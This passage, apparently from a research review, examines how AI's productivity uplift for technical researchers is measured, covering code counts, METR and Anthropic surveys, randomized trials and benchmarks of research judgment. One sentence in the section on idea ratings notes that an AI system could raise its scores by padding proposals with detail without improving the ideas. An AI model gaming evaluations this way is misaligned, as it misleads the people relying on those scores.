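The correction is rough, because the 95% interval for wordiness runs from 1.22 to 2.57 and the tools of early 2025 may have written code differently from today's. Kwa also argues that longer code can't explain most of the eightfold rise. By late 2025, when AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code, output per person was only 2.5 times the old level. It rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times over the next two quarters, even though he had heard that the newer models weren't much wordier. However, he notes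 that people who no longer have time to read the code may let it grow even longer.

Some of the code may also come from Cadillac tasks. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks, and completely reworking a project's statistics for a single check. If AI makes such a task 25 times as fast and someone thinks it is worth an hour, the result should be worth at least an hour of ordinary work, which is 1/25 of the time the task would have taken by hand. This minimum doesn't hold if researchers use their time badly, for instance by writing more code because they now enjoy it. Kwa's models all assume that researchers choose tasks to maximise research progress.

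AI probably helps with other work too, which would make uplift higher. If it made everything except coding 1.3 times as productive, the simple formula would give 3.22x instead of 2.83x. Kwa's own central estimate from coding agents alone is about 2.5x, and he notes that others at METR disagree. His colleague Nate Rush agrees that 2x is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on a single measure. Rush suggests that the code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that roughly half of it might have very little value, leaving about 2.5 times as much real code. The simple formula would then give 1.6x.

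Rush's objection seems right. The calculation assumes that the eightfold figure measures useful code, and reasonable corrections lower the result from nearly 3x to well below 2x. More detailed modelling won't resolve this without better data on the code itself. Even a reliable figure for researcher uplift would not be enough to determine the company's overall pace, which also depends on computing power.

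### Counts that are harder to inflate

The simplest improvement is to count only code that survives. A company could check how many of the lines merged in a given month are still in use six months later. Suppose 80% of lines survived that long before AI and 60% do now. An eightfold rise in merged code would then be a sixfold rise in surviving code. He and colleagues cite research in which code from autonomous agents changed more after it was written than human code did, so the correction could matter. But this measure undercounts research scripts that were only meant to run once, and it counts useless code that can survive because nobody deletes it.

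Companies can also count the features that people use. For an internal tool, they might count the researchers who ran it in its third month or the experiments that relied on it. An unused feature would then add nothing to the total, however many lines of code it contains. But use takes time to build up, and a tool for two specialists may be worth more than one that fifty people open occasionally.

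Studies should count defects separately, and by the harm they cause. If a team goes from merging 100 changes a month and undoing 5 to merging 300 and undoing 12, the share it undoes falls from 5% to 4%, but people have more than twice as many failures to deal with. Tracing serious incidents back to the changes that caused them is better than relying on this share. Anthropic already has such records. When it ran its automated reviewer on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

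These counts don't measure value directly, so someone has to judge it. Reviewers could rate a random sample of changes from before and after AI, without knowing each change's date or author. If a team used to merge 100 changes a month with an average value of 5 points and now merges 400 with an average of 2, the total value has risen 1.6x, from 500 points to 800, while the count has risen 4x. The reviewers would need to use the scale consistently, so that 4 points means twice as much value as 2. They may also recognise AI-written code, or misjudge work whose value becomes clear only later. But reviewers can rate a few hundred changes in a reasonable time, and padding a change with extra lines shouldn't raise its score.

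## Surveys that ask how much AI helped

Researchers can ask the people who did the work how much AI helped, instead of having reviewers judge what the work is worth. Surveys also cover reading, planning and other work that a code repository doesn't record. But the questions are hard to answer, because a respondent has to imagine the same month without AI, choose which tasks to compare and turn a vague impression into a number.

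Suppose a researcher worked 160 hours last month. She spent 100 hours on meetings and other work where AI made no difference, and 40 on experiments that would have taken 80 hours without AI. In the remaining 20 hours, she built small tools that would have taken 300 hours without AI, but she valued them at only about 20 hours of her ordinary work.

| How she understands the question | Calculation | Answer |
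|---|---|---|
| How much faster was the work she did with AI? | 380 hours / 60 hours | 6.3x |
| How much longer would the whole month's work have taken without AI? | 480 hours / 160 hours | 3x |
| How much more was her month worth? | 200 hours / 160 hours | 1.25x |

All three answers are correct. In practice she would also have to guess the 80 and the 300, since she never did that work by hand.

### Estimates checked against measured times

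METR's early-2025 trial randomized tasks, so Becker and colleagues could compare developers' impressions with a measured effect. Their exit survey asked how much AI had decreased or increased the time the tasks took. Developers were to enter 2 if AI had made them twice as fast, 0.5 if twice as slow, and 1 if it had made no difference.

| | Change in time when developers could use AI | Speedup factor |
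|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 1.32x |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% | 1.25x |
| Measured effect | +19% | 0.84x |

The developers' later estimate was too optimistic by about 40 percentage points. Random error in the measured effect can't easily explain this gap, because the estimate would still be 22 points too optimistic if the true effect were a 2% slowdown, the most favourable end of the confidence interval.

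The developers' forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times on AI tasks and 0.59 on the others, so they knew roughly which tasks would be long. But AI's effect is the difference between two times, and nobody did the same task both with and without AI. Some developers may have mistaken less effort for less time. Memory may also have played a part, since the exit interviews took place between a day and about six weeks after each developer's last task. Outsiders' predictions were even less accurate, although the researchers offered to pay them for accuracy. The 34 economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and the 54 machine learning experts predicted 38%.

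A sample of 16 is enough to show that skilled people can use AI for weeks and still be wrong about whether it saves them time, but it can't be used to correct surveys about the agents of 2026. If an agent now does in ten minutes what used to take a day, the saving may be much harder to misjudge. But people who no longer write code by hand may have forgotten how long it takes.

Even if the error had stayed the same, researchers wouldn't know how to correct for it. Suppose someone reports a speedup of 3x. Relative to work without AI, the developers' tasks took about 1.5 times as long as they believed. If the same ratio applies here, the true speedup is 3x divided by 1.5, or 2x. But if people overestimate the share of time saved by 39 percentage points, the true saving is 28% rather than 67%, a speedup of 1.4x.

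METR knows of no other study that has both surveyed people about AI's effect on them and measured that effect in a field experiment. Surveys have generally found larger gains than experiments, but most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later. Improvements in AI could therefore explain some of the gap.

### METR's survey of technical workers

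Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people in technical jobs. They included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 other researchers and 48 founders or managers. This was a *convenience sample* of people METR could easily reach through GitHub, academic directories, X and its staff's contacts. Only about 2% of those it emailed took part, although it paid roughly 70% of the participants an average of $200 each. Half of the participants regularly used Claude Code, so the group probably used AI more than most technical workers.

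METR defined value as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable", and asked about it in three ways:

- How many months would you have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- How many copies of you, without AI, would your team need to hire to replace you?
- What fraction of the value of your work would you have produced without AI?

The median answers to the three questions, converted to the same scale, were between 1.4x and 2x. The median reported speed change was 3x. METR also asked one of the value questions about three dates. The median respondent recalled 1.3x for March 2025, estimated 2x for March 2026 and forecast 2.5x for March 2027.

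The months and fraction questions should give nearly the same result, because someone who would need two months to match last month's work would have produced about half of it in one month. METR was surprised that the answers differed meaningfully. If the same people answer two versions of one question differently in a single sitting, small differences in the medians between surveys are weak evidence of a real change.

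METR points out that the recalled 1.3x is close to the speedup that developers in its early-2025 trial expected. But AI slowed those developers down, so the match suggests that people's beliefs about early 2025 have been fairly stable, not that they were accurate.

To find careless answers, METR flagged contradictions and gave points for them. A respondent got three points if one measure implied that AI made them at least 1.25 times as productive and another implied 0.8 times or less. They got one point if their months and copies answers differed by a factor of three. METR removed 10 of the original 359 respondents for having too many points. About a third of respondents had no flags. The most common problem was a list of activities that added up to an impossible amount of working time.

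Most of the survey's main results don't depend on how strict this filter is, though the median speed change can vary with it. The three value measures were moderately correlated. But none of these checks can detect an error that affects every answer in the same way. For example, someone who wrongly believes that AI doubles her output will consistently answer two months, two copies and one half.

METR's own staff reported the smallest value gains of any subgroup. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier trial and corrected their estimates in the right direction, but they may have corrected too much, or AI may help less with their work. The difference could also arise because staff responded at a far higher rate than the people METR emailed, so enthusiasts may have had less influence on the staff median.

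METR also looked closely at the seven respondents who reported gains of at least 10x on two or more value measures. It could see public results for two and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others described agents doing things that METR found hard to believe. One seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity rather than value. METR had too little information to judge the last two.

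Seven answers out of 349 can barely move a median, so this review provides little evidence about whether the typical respondent exaggerated. Those seven answers could still have a large effect on an average. For example, if five people answer 1x, 1.5x, 2x, 2x and 20x, the median is 2x but the average is 5.3x.

### Anthropic's surveys of its staff

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier, with a 20% productivity gain. Posts in internal chat channels brought in 68 of the responses, and direct messages to 207 people on selected teams brought in the other 64. The answers weren't anonymous, and Anthropic acknowledges that staff may have exaggerated the benefits of the company's own product.

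"Productivity" could mean any of the three quantities in the example at the start of this section. The staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. If the 27% and the 59% are both shares of output, that work made up about 16% of everything they produced. For someone whose output rose from 100 units to 150, about 24 of the extra 50 units would then be work they would otherwise have skipped. The value of the 50% gain depends heavily on what those 24 units were worth.

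Asking about time and output separately revealed differences that a single productivity figure would hide. For almost every type of coding task, staff reported a modest net fall in time spent and a larger rise in output. But their answers about time were split, and some reported spending much longer on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to debug or clean up its code.

Anthropic offers two reasons to believe the 50% figure. Merged pull requests per engineer rose by 67% when its engineers adopted Claude Code, but that count has problems of its own. Anthropic also argues that its staff avoid giving Claude the kinds of task on which METR found a slowdown. This could well make their gains larger, but it doesn't show that they estimate those gains accurately. The developers in METR's trial were also free to do any task without AI, and they still misjudged its effect.

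In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams about Mythos Preview, then its newest model. The median respondent estimated that they produced around four times as much output with it as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. The restriction to such projects is an improvement because it excludes projects people took on only because of AI. It doesn't necessarily exclude extra tasks within a project, such as an unneeded dashboard for an experiment that would have happened anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was "somewhat lower" but still finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

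Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises how Anthropic first reported this result in the model's system card (a document describing its capabilities and risks). Redwood, an AI safety organisation, objects that readers couldn't tell what the question was or how long people had spent answering it. It lists four things "uplift" might have meant: everyone working faster at everything, having more staff, doing the same week's work in less time, or AI doing a larger share of the work. The post's low-confidence guess for the first is about 1.55x.

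That guess isn't evidence that staff answered the poll wrongly. In the example at the start of this section, AI makes the researcher 6.3 times as fast at one part of her work and makes a month of her work worth 1.25 times as much. The 4x and 1.55x figures could both be true of Anthropic for the same reason. But reading the 4x as a fourfold rise in the company's effective workforce goes well beyond what the published wording supports.

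A smaller survey in the same system card suggests how much answers depend on how people understand the question. Anthropic asked 18 people about Mythos Preview's strengths and limitations. One thought it could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months' work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as happened with the previous model, but it didn't do so this time.

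Discussion can clear up misunderstandings, but it can also lead people towards the answer the interviewer expects. Anthropic had an interest in low numbers, because high ones would have suggested that the model was close to a threshold in its safety policy. An outside interviewer with a fixed script would be more credible.

### Proposed improvements

METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed because value is closer to what matters for research progress, though it accepts that people find value harder to think about. Respondents might do better if they first listed last month's main results and marked the ones they would have dropped without AI. The researcher in the example would then notice that her 300-hour tools were not worth 300 hours. But a longer form would be more tiring, and many of METR's participants already complained of fatigue.

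Redwood Research would rather hear from employees who understand the different meanings of uplift and have thought about them in detail than from a representative sample. Such people are less likely to confuse speed with value. But if they have all read the same few studies, their answers may mostly repeat those studies. This could also explain the low figures from METR's staff.

METR also suggests surveying managers or productivity researchers, who are closer to being experts on whether spending on AI tools pays off. A manager can see whether a team delivers more than before, and doesn't have to judge her own skill. But she may know less about how long each job took, and she may have approved the budget for the tools. Platformer, a technology newsletter, points out that managers benefit from feeling productive with AI, while workers have reason to be wary of using it too effectively. The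 economists' forecasts in the early-2025 trial are another reason for caution, although the economists were predicting a result from a description of the study, not observing a team they knew.

Surveying the same people again would help researchers track changes in uplift more than it would help them measure its size. Anthropic's figures of 1.5x in August 2025 and 4x in March 2026 come from different questions and partly different groups, so the increase can't be read as a change in uplift. METR wants to repeat its survey with the same participants and compare their forecasts for 2027 with what they report that year. But participants who forecast 2.5x and later report 2.5x may simply have kept the same belief. A repeated survey would be more informative if some respondents also took part in a trial, because researchers could then see whether the gap between estimated and measured effects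 was shrinking.

### What people would accept for losing AI

Economists can also ask about *willingness to accept*, the smallest payment for which someone would give something up. The median participant in METR's survey said they would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for one month. If people's pay matched the value of their work, this would imply an uplift of 1/(1 − 0.29), or 1.4x, which is at the bottom of the range from the value questions.

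METR regards this as weak evidence. It had Claude estimate each person's salary from their employer and location, and respondents' answers varied widely, with some above 100% of the estimated salary. More fundamentally, most employees don't receive the value of their extra output. Someone on a fixed salary might pay nothing for a tool that doubles their output, while a colleague might pay a lot to avoid tedious work even if AI saved no time.

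METR would also like to ask employers how much money they would accept to give up AI, since they receive most of its value, although they too would have to guess what their team would produce without it. It also suggests asking people what they would accept for losing other tools. If someone wanted 29% of her salary for AI, 50% for the internet and 40% for her calendar, the total would exceed her salary, and researchers could not treat any of the answers as a share of her output.

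Respondents can also exaggerate a hypothetical price without losing anything. METR therefore suggests taking away respondents' AI access for a month with some probability. A standard way to do this is to have each person name the lowest price she would accept to give up AI for a month, and then draw an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she receives the offer and loses AI for the month. Otherwise she keeps AI and receives nothing. Her best choice is then to name her true price. Suppose a month of AI access is worth $3,000 to her. If she names $5,000 and the offer is $4,000, she misses a gain of $1,000. If she names $1,000 and the offer is $2,000, she gives up AI for $1,000 less than it is worth to her.

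The random offers would also create a small trial. Among people who named the same price, who loses AI would be random, so researchers could compare the work of those who lost it with the work of those who kept it over the month, then check the result against both groups' survey answers. Paying 50 people an average of $5,000 would cost $250,000, before counting any work lost. The trial would also exclude people whose price is above the highest offer, since they would all keep AI. The developers who refused METR's offer of $50 an hour to do half their work without AI would probably ask for a lot to give it up for a whole month.

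## Measures for research work beyond coding

A survey can cover a researcher's whole month of work, but it doesn't show which parts AI improved, and counts of code cover only one part. Another approach is to divide research into stages and choose a measure for each.

| Stage | Possible measure | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Experts' ratings of proposed ideas | Ratings can differ a lot from results |
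| Reading | Relevant papers found | A long list doesn't show that anyone understood them |
| Designing experiments | Computing time needed to reach a given result | Works only for problems with a clear score |
| Running experiments | Protocols (written procedures) completed | Ignores whether the experiment was worth doing |
| Interpreting results | Experts' view of whether the conclusions follow | Needs experts who know the question well |
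| Writing | Papers and citations | They arrive long after the work |

Measuring only one stage of research can give a misleading picture of the overall speedup. For example, if AI doubles the number of experiments a team completes but halves the share worth doing, the team completes no more worthwhile experiments than before.

### Papers, patents and citations

Published papers reflect every stage of research, but they may describe work that began a year or more earlier with older AI tools, and citations take even longer to accumulate. Conference acceptance comes sooner but is a noisy sign of quality. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and that rerunning the review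 would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances.

In 2025, MIT stated that it had no confidence in the data behind the best-known study of AI's effect on later outputs, which Toner-Rodgers (2024) had written there. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* described a large US firm that gave 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing materials, with teams starting in random order. Toner-Rodgers claimed that new materials rose by 44%, patent filings by 39% and product prototypes by 17%. He also claimed to measure novelty, for instance by how far the new compounds' structures differed from known ones.

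None of those figures should count as evidence. The measures are sensible, and gains could plausibly shrink between discovery and product, but plausible results still need data that someone else has checked. A similar study would need the firm or an independent auditor to confirm that the trial took place and that the records are genuine.

### Ideas before and after someone tries them

Experts can rate an idea in minutes, long before it leads to a paper. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether such ratings predict results. The study used project ideas in language processing that experts had already rated, some from human researchers and others from an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper. Expert reviewers then scored the projects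 without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average overall score out of 10 | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Before execution | 4.60 | 5.38 |
| After execution | 3.97 | 3.41 |
| Change | −0.63 | −1.98 |

The scores of AI ideas fell significantly more than those of human ideas and ended up lower, but with only 43 projects the final difference could be due to chance. Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for AI ideas, higher excitement ratings before execution tended to go with lower ones afterward.

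The early reviewers often assumed that a method would work, while the later reviewers could see whether it did. The later reviewers also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. In six AI projects, the researchers replaced a planned human-rater study with a cheaper automatic one, but leaving those projects out doesn't change the main result. The model is old and all the ideas were about prompting language models, so the gap may be different for today's AI. The weak correlation is still a good reason not to treat ratings of untested ideas as a measure of research output.

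Ratings are also noisy and depend on presentation. In a small comparison of research ideas in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), two experts agreed on 58% of judgments, compared with about 50% expected by chance. *Ideation Arena* (2026) found that experts' overall ratings closely followed how specific a proposal was. When the competing AI systems had similar ratings, experts preferred the longer proposal in 53% to 59% of comparisons. An AI system could therefore raise its scores by adding detail to every proposal without improving the ideas.

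Carrying out ideas gives better evidence but takes a lot of work. The 43 projects took about 4,400 hours, not counting reviews. *IdeaScientist* (2026) points out that the result also depends on the skill of whoever does the work. Si and colleagues limited this problem by assigning ideas at random and asking reviewers how faithfully each project followed its idea.

The problem may be smaller for narrow ideas about training a model. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had two AI models implement the same 66 ideas. For 58 of them, the two results differed by no more than a quarter of the typical spread of outcomes on the task.

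### Choosing the next experiment

Researchers rarely have the time or computing power to try every idea, so predicting which ones will work is valuable. Bansal and colleagues asked five AI models to predict how 269 ideas would change the score on machine learning tasks, then compared the predictions with the measured changes. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the change correctly for 82% of ideas. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49, meaning they accounted for about half of the variation in the measured changes.

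Under a simple statistical model, a predictor's top-ranked idea brings a fraction √R² of the gain from the best idea, with both gains measured from the average idea. For Opus 5.5, that fraction is √0.49, or 70%. How much a researcher benefits from using Opus 5.5 depends on how well she would choose without it. If her own first choice would bring 60% of the gain from the best idea, following Opus 5.5's choice would multiply her gain by 70/60, or about 1.2. Measuring this factor would require her own predictions for the same ideas.

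The choice of comparison also mattered in *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), which tested how well agents rank their own research proposals. Six models read recent papers, proposed five small experiments at a time and ranked them. Another agent then attempted all 415 proposals. The agents' first choice matched the experiment that AI auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But picking the experiment the agent had written first did about as well. The difference was 3 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 15, so the ranking may have added little. Models made every judgment of quality, and they may share blind spots.

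*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human experts at choosing experiments and interpreting results on eight AI research tasks. The same coding agent did all the programming, to keep coding ability constant. Each attempt had 40 hours on one AI chip. The researchers recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach a given score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

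This factor applies to computing time on problems with a clear score and quick feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn report that the factor has doubled about every three months among leading models since December 2025. The models' final scores relative to the experts' doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two trends can differ because progress often slows late in an attempt. If an expert spends her last twenty hours improving her score by 5%, a model that does only slightly better early on could match her final score in half the time.

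The experts in the baseline had no AI help designing experiments. Estimating uplift would require another group of experts who use the model while choosing experiments, since they might catch its mistakes or be misled by it.

### Anthropic's test of next steps

Anthropic tested its models on a similar kind of judgment, using its researchers' own work. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a direction that turned out to be a detour, all from Claude Code sessions between January and March 2026. Claude models proposed a next step based on the session up to that point. A separate Claude, with access to how the session ended, judged whether the model's choice or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

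These figures don't show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers' decisions had room for improvement. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If one decision in ten were a detour and the other nine were strong, a model that won 64% of the time on detours and 20% of the time on strong decisions would make the better choice about 24% of the time overall. Anthropic acknowledges that the test isn't a like-for-like comparison and uses the human choice as a baseline for comparing models over time.

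The win rate isn't a productivity estimate either. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions in the original sessions, so the judge could see the results of the researcher's choice but had to guess what the model's would have been. The percentage also doesn't account for how much time avoiding each mistake would save, which could be ten minutes or a week. And a researcher benefits only if she can tell the good suggestions from the bad ones.

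### Making training code faster

Anthropic's other test has a more objective score. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

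The 52x is a speedup in the program's running time, so it is not a productivity estimate either. Anthropic warns that the gain depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Engineers have presumably already removed much of the waste from the code for an expensive training run, so that code would leave less room.

Even a real 52x gain could have only a small effect on a project. If a project takes 40 hours and the researcher spends 5 of them waiting for training, cutting the wait to six minutes would reduce the total to 35.1 hours, a speedup of 1.14x. Faster training might also let her run more experiments, but their value would depend on which ones she chose. The test is better evidence of Claude's improvement at optimizing code than of how much it speeds up research.

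### Laboratory work that few people finish

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) counted completed procedures in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to have access to either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models from that period. Participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

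The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was therefore 0.79 times the rate without it, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it. With two more successes, the AI group would have had the higher rate.

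Rare outcomes like this need very large trials. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 9.2%, a factor of 1.4, with 80% power would take about 1,600 people in each group. Success at growing cells was much more common, at 55.3% without AI, so detecting a rise by the same factor would take only about 70 people per group. In the trial, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059).

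Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model after the trial that combined results from all five tasks. It estimates that AI multiplies the chance of completing a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), which is not a measure of speedup. For the three core tasks together, the model's estimate of 1.32 is higher than the observed 0.79 because it also uses results from tasks that more people completed.

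That borrowing is reasonable to the extent that AI helps similarly with different tasks, and the model allows for some variation. The transcripts suggest that the help varied considerably. Participants got useful instructions for growing cells, but the AI models often gave them the wrong DNA sequences and materials for assembling DNA.

Measures of partial progress make AI look more helpful. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed the step. This sounds far more decisive than 5.2% against 6.6%, but the steps are not independent, since anyone who completes a late step has also completed the earlier ones. If AI only helps people get started, so that 80 of 100 people with it start a task and 60 of 100 without it do, and half of each group drops out at every later step, the AI group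 will still lead at every step, by 40 to 30 and then by 20 to 15.

A second model avoids this double counting by using how far each person got in each task. It puts the probability that AI helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task. Together with the other results, this suggests a modest benefit, but the trial can't rule out that AI made no difference to completing the work.

The completion rate is the better measure of whether novices can carry out the whole procedure. Partial progress is more informative about learning, because a person who has got further may be able to finish soon. Neither measure is very informative about working biologists, who already know how to grow cells, and neither shows whether an experiment was worth doing.

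### Having the original authors review the work

Judging the value of research usually requires someone who knows the question well. Kirgis and colleagues therefore gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, and an author from each team reviewed the result as they would a conference paper. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the reviewers had already spent months on the questions. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from a model's expected inputs.

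Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 for six days, with $3,000 for AI use and a separate computing budget. The agents did all the engineering, including fixing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Humans helped only by repairing a bug in the agent software, extending the deadline and asking for a clearer rewrite. But both reviewers rejected the papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

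The reviews and logs show where the work failed, which a count of experiments would have missed:

- The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas, but the agents dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five.
- The reviewers praised the agents' search of the literature, but the final papers had only 16 and 36 references, compared with 52 and 69 in the originals.
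- One agent concluded from a few failed attempts that no method of that kind could work. Its reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy.
- Both reviewers found the writing hard to follow, and one paper had no figures in its main text, where the original had 15.

AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same problems, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software had similar failures.

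Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents would fail at such work. The reviewers were also coauthors of the study, knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. But the reviewers' criticisms were specific, and the researchers published the reviews so that others could check them.

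Agents could still be useful to researchers despite the rejections, because the study tested them working almost alone and didn't measure how much time they would save someone who supervised them. A researcher who looked at the results every evening might have told the agent to use better data or return to an earlier hypothesis, while still leaving it to do the engineering.

A trial of uplift could use the same kind of review. Researchers who had not seen an unpublished paper would receive its question, a fixed budget and several weeks, and would be randomly assigned to work with or without AI. The paper's authors would score every result without knowing who had used AI, ideally with separate scores for the design, the conclusions and the writing. Such a trial would be expensive and would need many questions, since one researcher's good idea could easily affect the scores more than AI does.

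## Why published estimates disagree

Published estimates of how much AI helps with technical work range from a 19% slowdown to an eightfold rise in code. The table gives eight of the main figures as factors, where 1x means no change, but they measure different things.

| Source | Headline figure | Factor | People and tasks | Tool and date | Comparison | Run or paid for by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
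| Peng and colleagues | 56% less time | 2.3x | 95 freelancers, one simple web server | Copilot, 2022 | Freelancers without Copilot | GitHub, which sells Copilot |
| Cui and colleagues | 26% more pull requests | 1.26x | 4,867 developers, ordinary work | Copilot, 2022–23 | Colleagues without access | Three employers, including Microsoft, GitHub's owner |
| Paradis and colleagues | 21% less time | 1.3x | 96 Google engineers, one logging service | Google's internal tools, 2024 | Engineers without the tools | Google |
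| METR's first trial | 19% more time | 0.84x | 16 maintainers, their own tasks | Mostly Cursor, early 2025 | The same people's no-AI tasks | METR |
| METR's second trial | 18% less time | 1.22x | 10 returning developers, their own tasks | Newer tools, from August 2025 | The same people's no-AI tasks | METR |
| METR's survey | 3 times as fast | 3x | 349 technical workers, ordinary work | Any AI tools, early 2026 | Respondents' idea of work without AI | METR |
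| Anthropic's staff poll | 4 times the output | 4x | 130 research staff, their usual projects | Mythos Preview, March 2026 | Respondents' idea of work without AI | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's code count | 8 times the merged code | 8x | Anthropic's engineers, ordinary work | Claude, 2026 | The company's engineers in 2024 | Anthropic |

### Sources of the disagreement

Published estimates disagree partly because they measure different quantities. Even a single study can produce several figures, any of which could be quoted as the effect on productivity. As Imas notes, Cui and colleagues estimated that Copilot raised completed pull requests by 26%, commits by 14% and builds (attempts to turn code into a working program) by 38%. The share of builds that succeeded fell by 5.5 percentage points.

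The choice of comparison group can change the sign of the result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined experiments on many kinds of work and found that people with AI did better on average than people alone. But in the experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

The tools in the table span four years, from the Copilot of 2022 to agents that can work alone for an hour or more. In *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) added coding studies from 2022 to 2025 to their average in order of publication and found that the average effect did not rise. They suggest that better models may not be the main driver of productivity gains. Their data are weak evidence for this, because seven of the nine studies whose underlying model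 they list used GPT-3 or a model derived from it, including one from 2025. A running average also changes slowly. If ten studies find a 10% gain and an eleventh, with a much better tool, finds 60%, the average rises only to 14.5%.

Differences in people and tasks probably matter a lot. Maier and colleagues report effects as *Hedges' g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. The average effect was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two did not differ significantly from zero. The setting accounted for about 36% of the variation between studies. This fits the suspicion that studies using well-defined tasks overstate AI's benefits. But all seven laboratory studies measured time, while three of the four open-source studies counted commits, so the choice of measure may explain part of the difference.

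Bias can push estimates in either direction. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and found that results based on people's perceptions were more favourable than those based on objective measures. However, withheld tasks probably made the estimate from METR's second trial too low. The true effects are therefore probably closer together than that trial's 1.22x and the survey's 3x.

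It is often hard to work out why two studies disagree. Wittig and colleagues found that only 15 of the 27 papers that explicitly measured productivity discussed any other factor that might have influenced the result. Those 15 papers listed 44 such factors in total, 21 of them in a single paper, evidently METR's first trial.

Chance can explain only some of the differences between published estimates. The 95% intervals for Peng's trial (1.3x to 9x), Google's (0.97x to 1.7x) and Cui's (about 1.06x to 1.46x) all include 1.4x. If the three trials had measured the same quantity, chance alone could explain why their headline figures differ. The interval for METR's first trial (0.72x to 0.98x) doesn't overlap with Peng's or Cui's, so something besides chance must explain that difference.

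### From 3x to 0.84x

METR's first trial found that developers worked 0.84 times as fast with AI in early 2025. A year later, the median respondent to METR's survey reported being 3 times as fast, which is 3.6 times the trial's figure. The two figures can be roughly reconciled because METR also asked survey respondents about value and about March 2025, and asked the trial's developers to estimate their own speedup.

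| Change to the comparison | Factor before | Factor after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the respondents' answer about value instead of speed | 3x | 2x | 1.50 |
| Use their answer for March 2025 instead of March 2026 | 2x | 1.3x | 1.54 |
| Use the trial developers' own estimate of time saved | 1.3x | 1.25x | 1.04 |
| Use the measured time instead of that estimate | 1.25x | 0.84x | 1.49 |

The four ratios multiply to 3.6. On a logarithmic scale, the wording of the question, the date and the developers' misjudgment each account for about a third of the gap.

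Only the estimate of the misjudgment is based on measured work, and that estimate is uncertain. At the most favourable end of the trial's interval, the misjudgment falls from 1.49 to 1.28 and the whole gap from 3.6 to 3.1.

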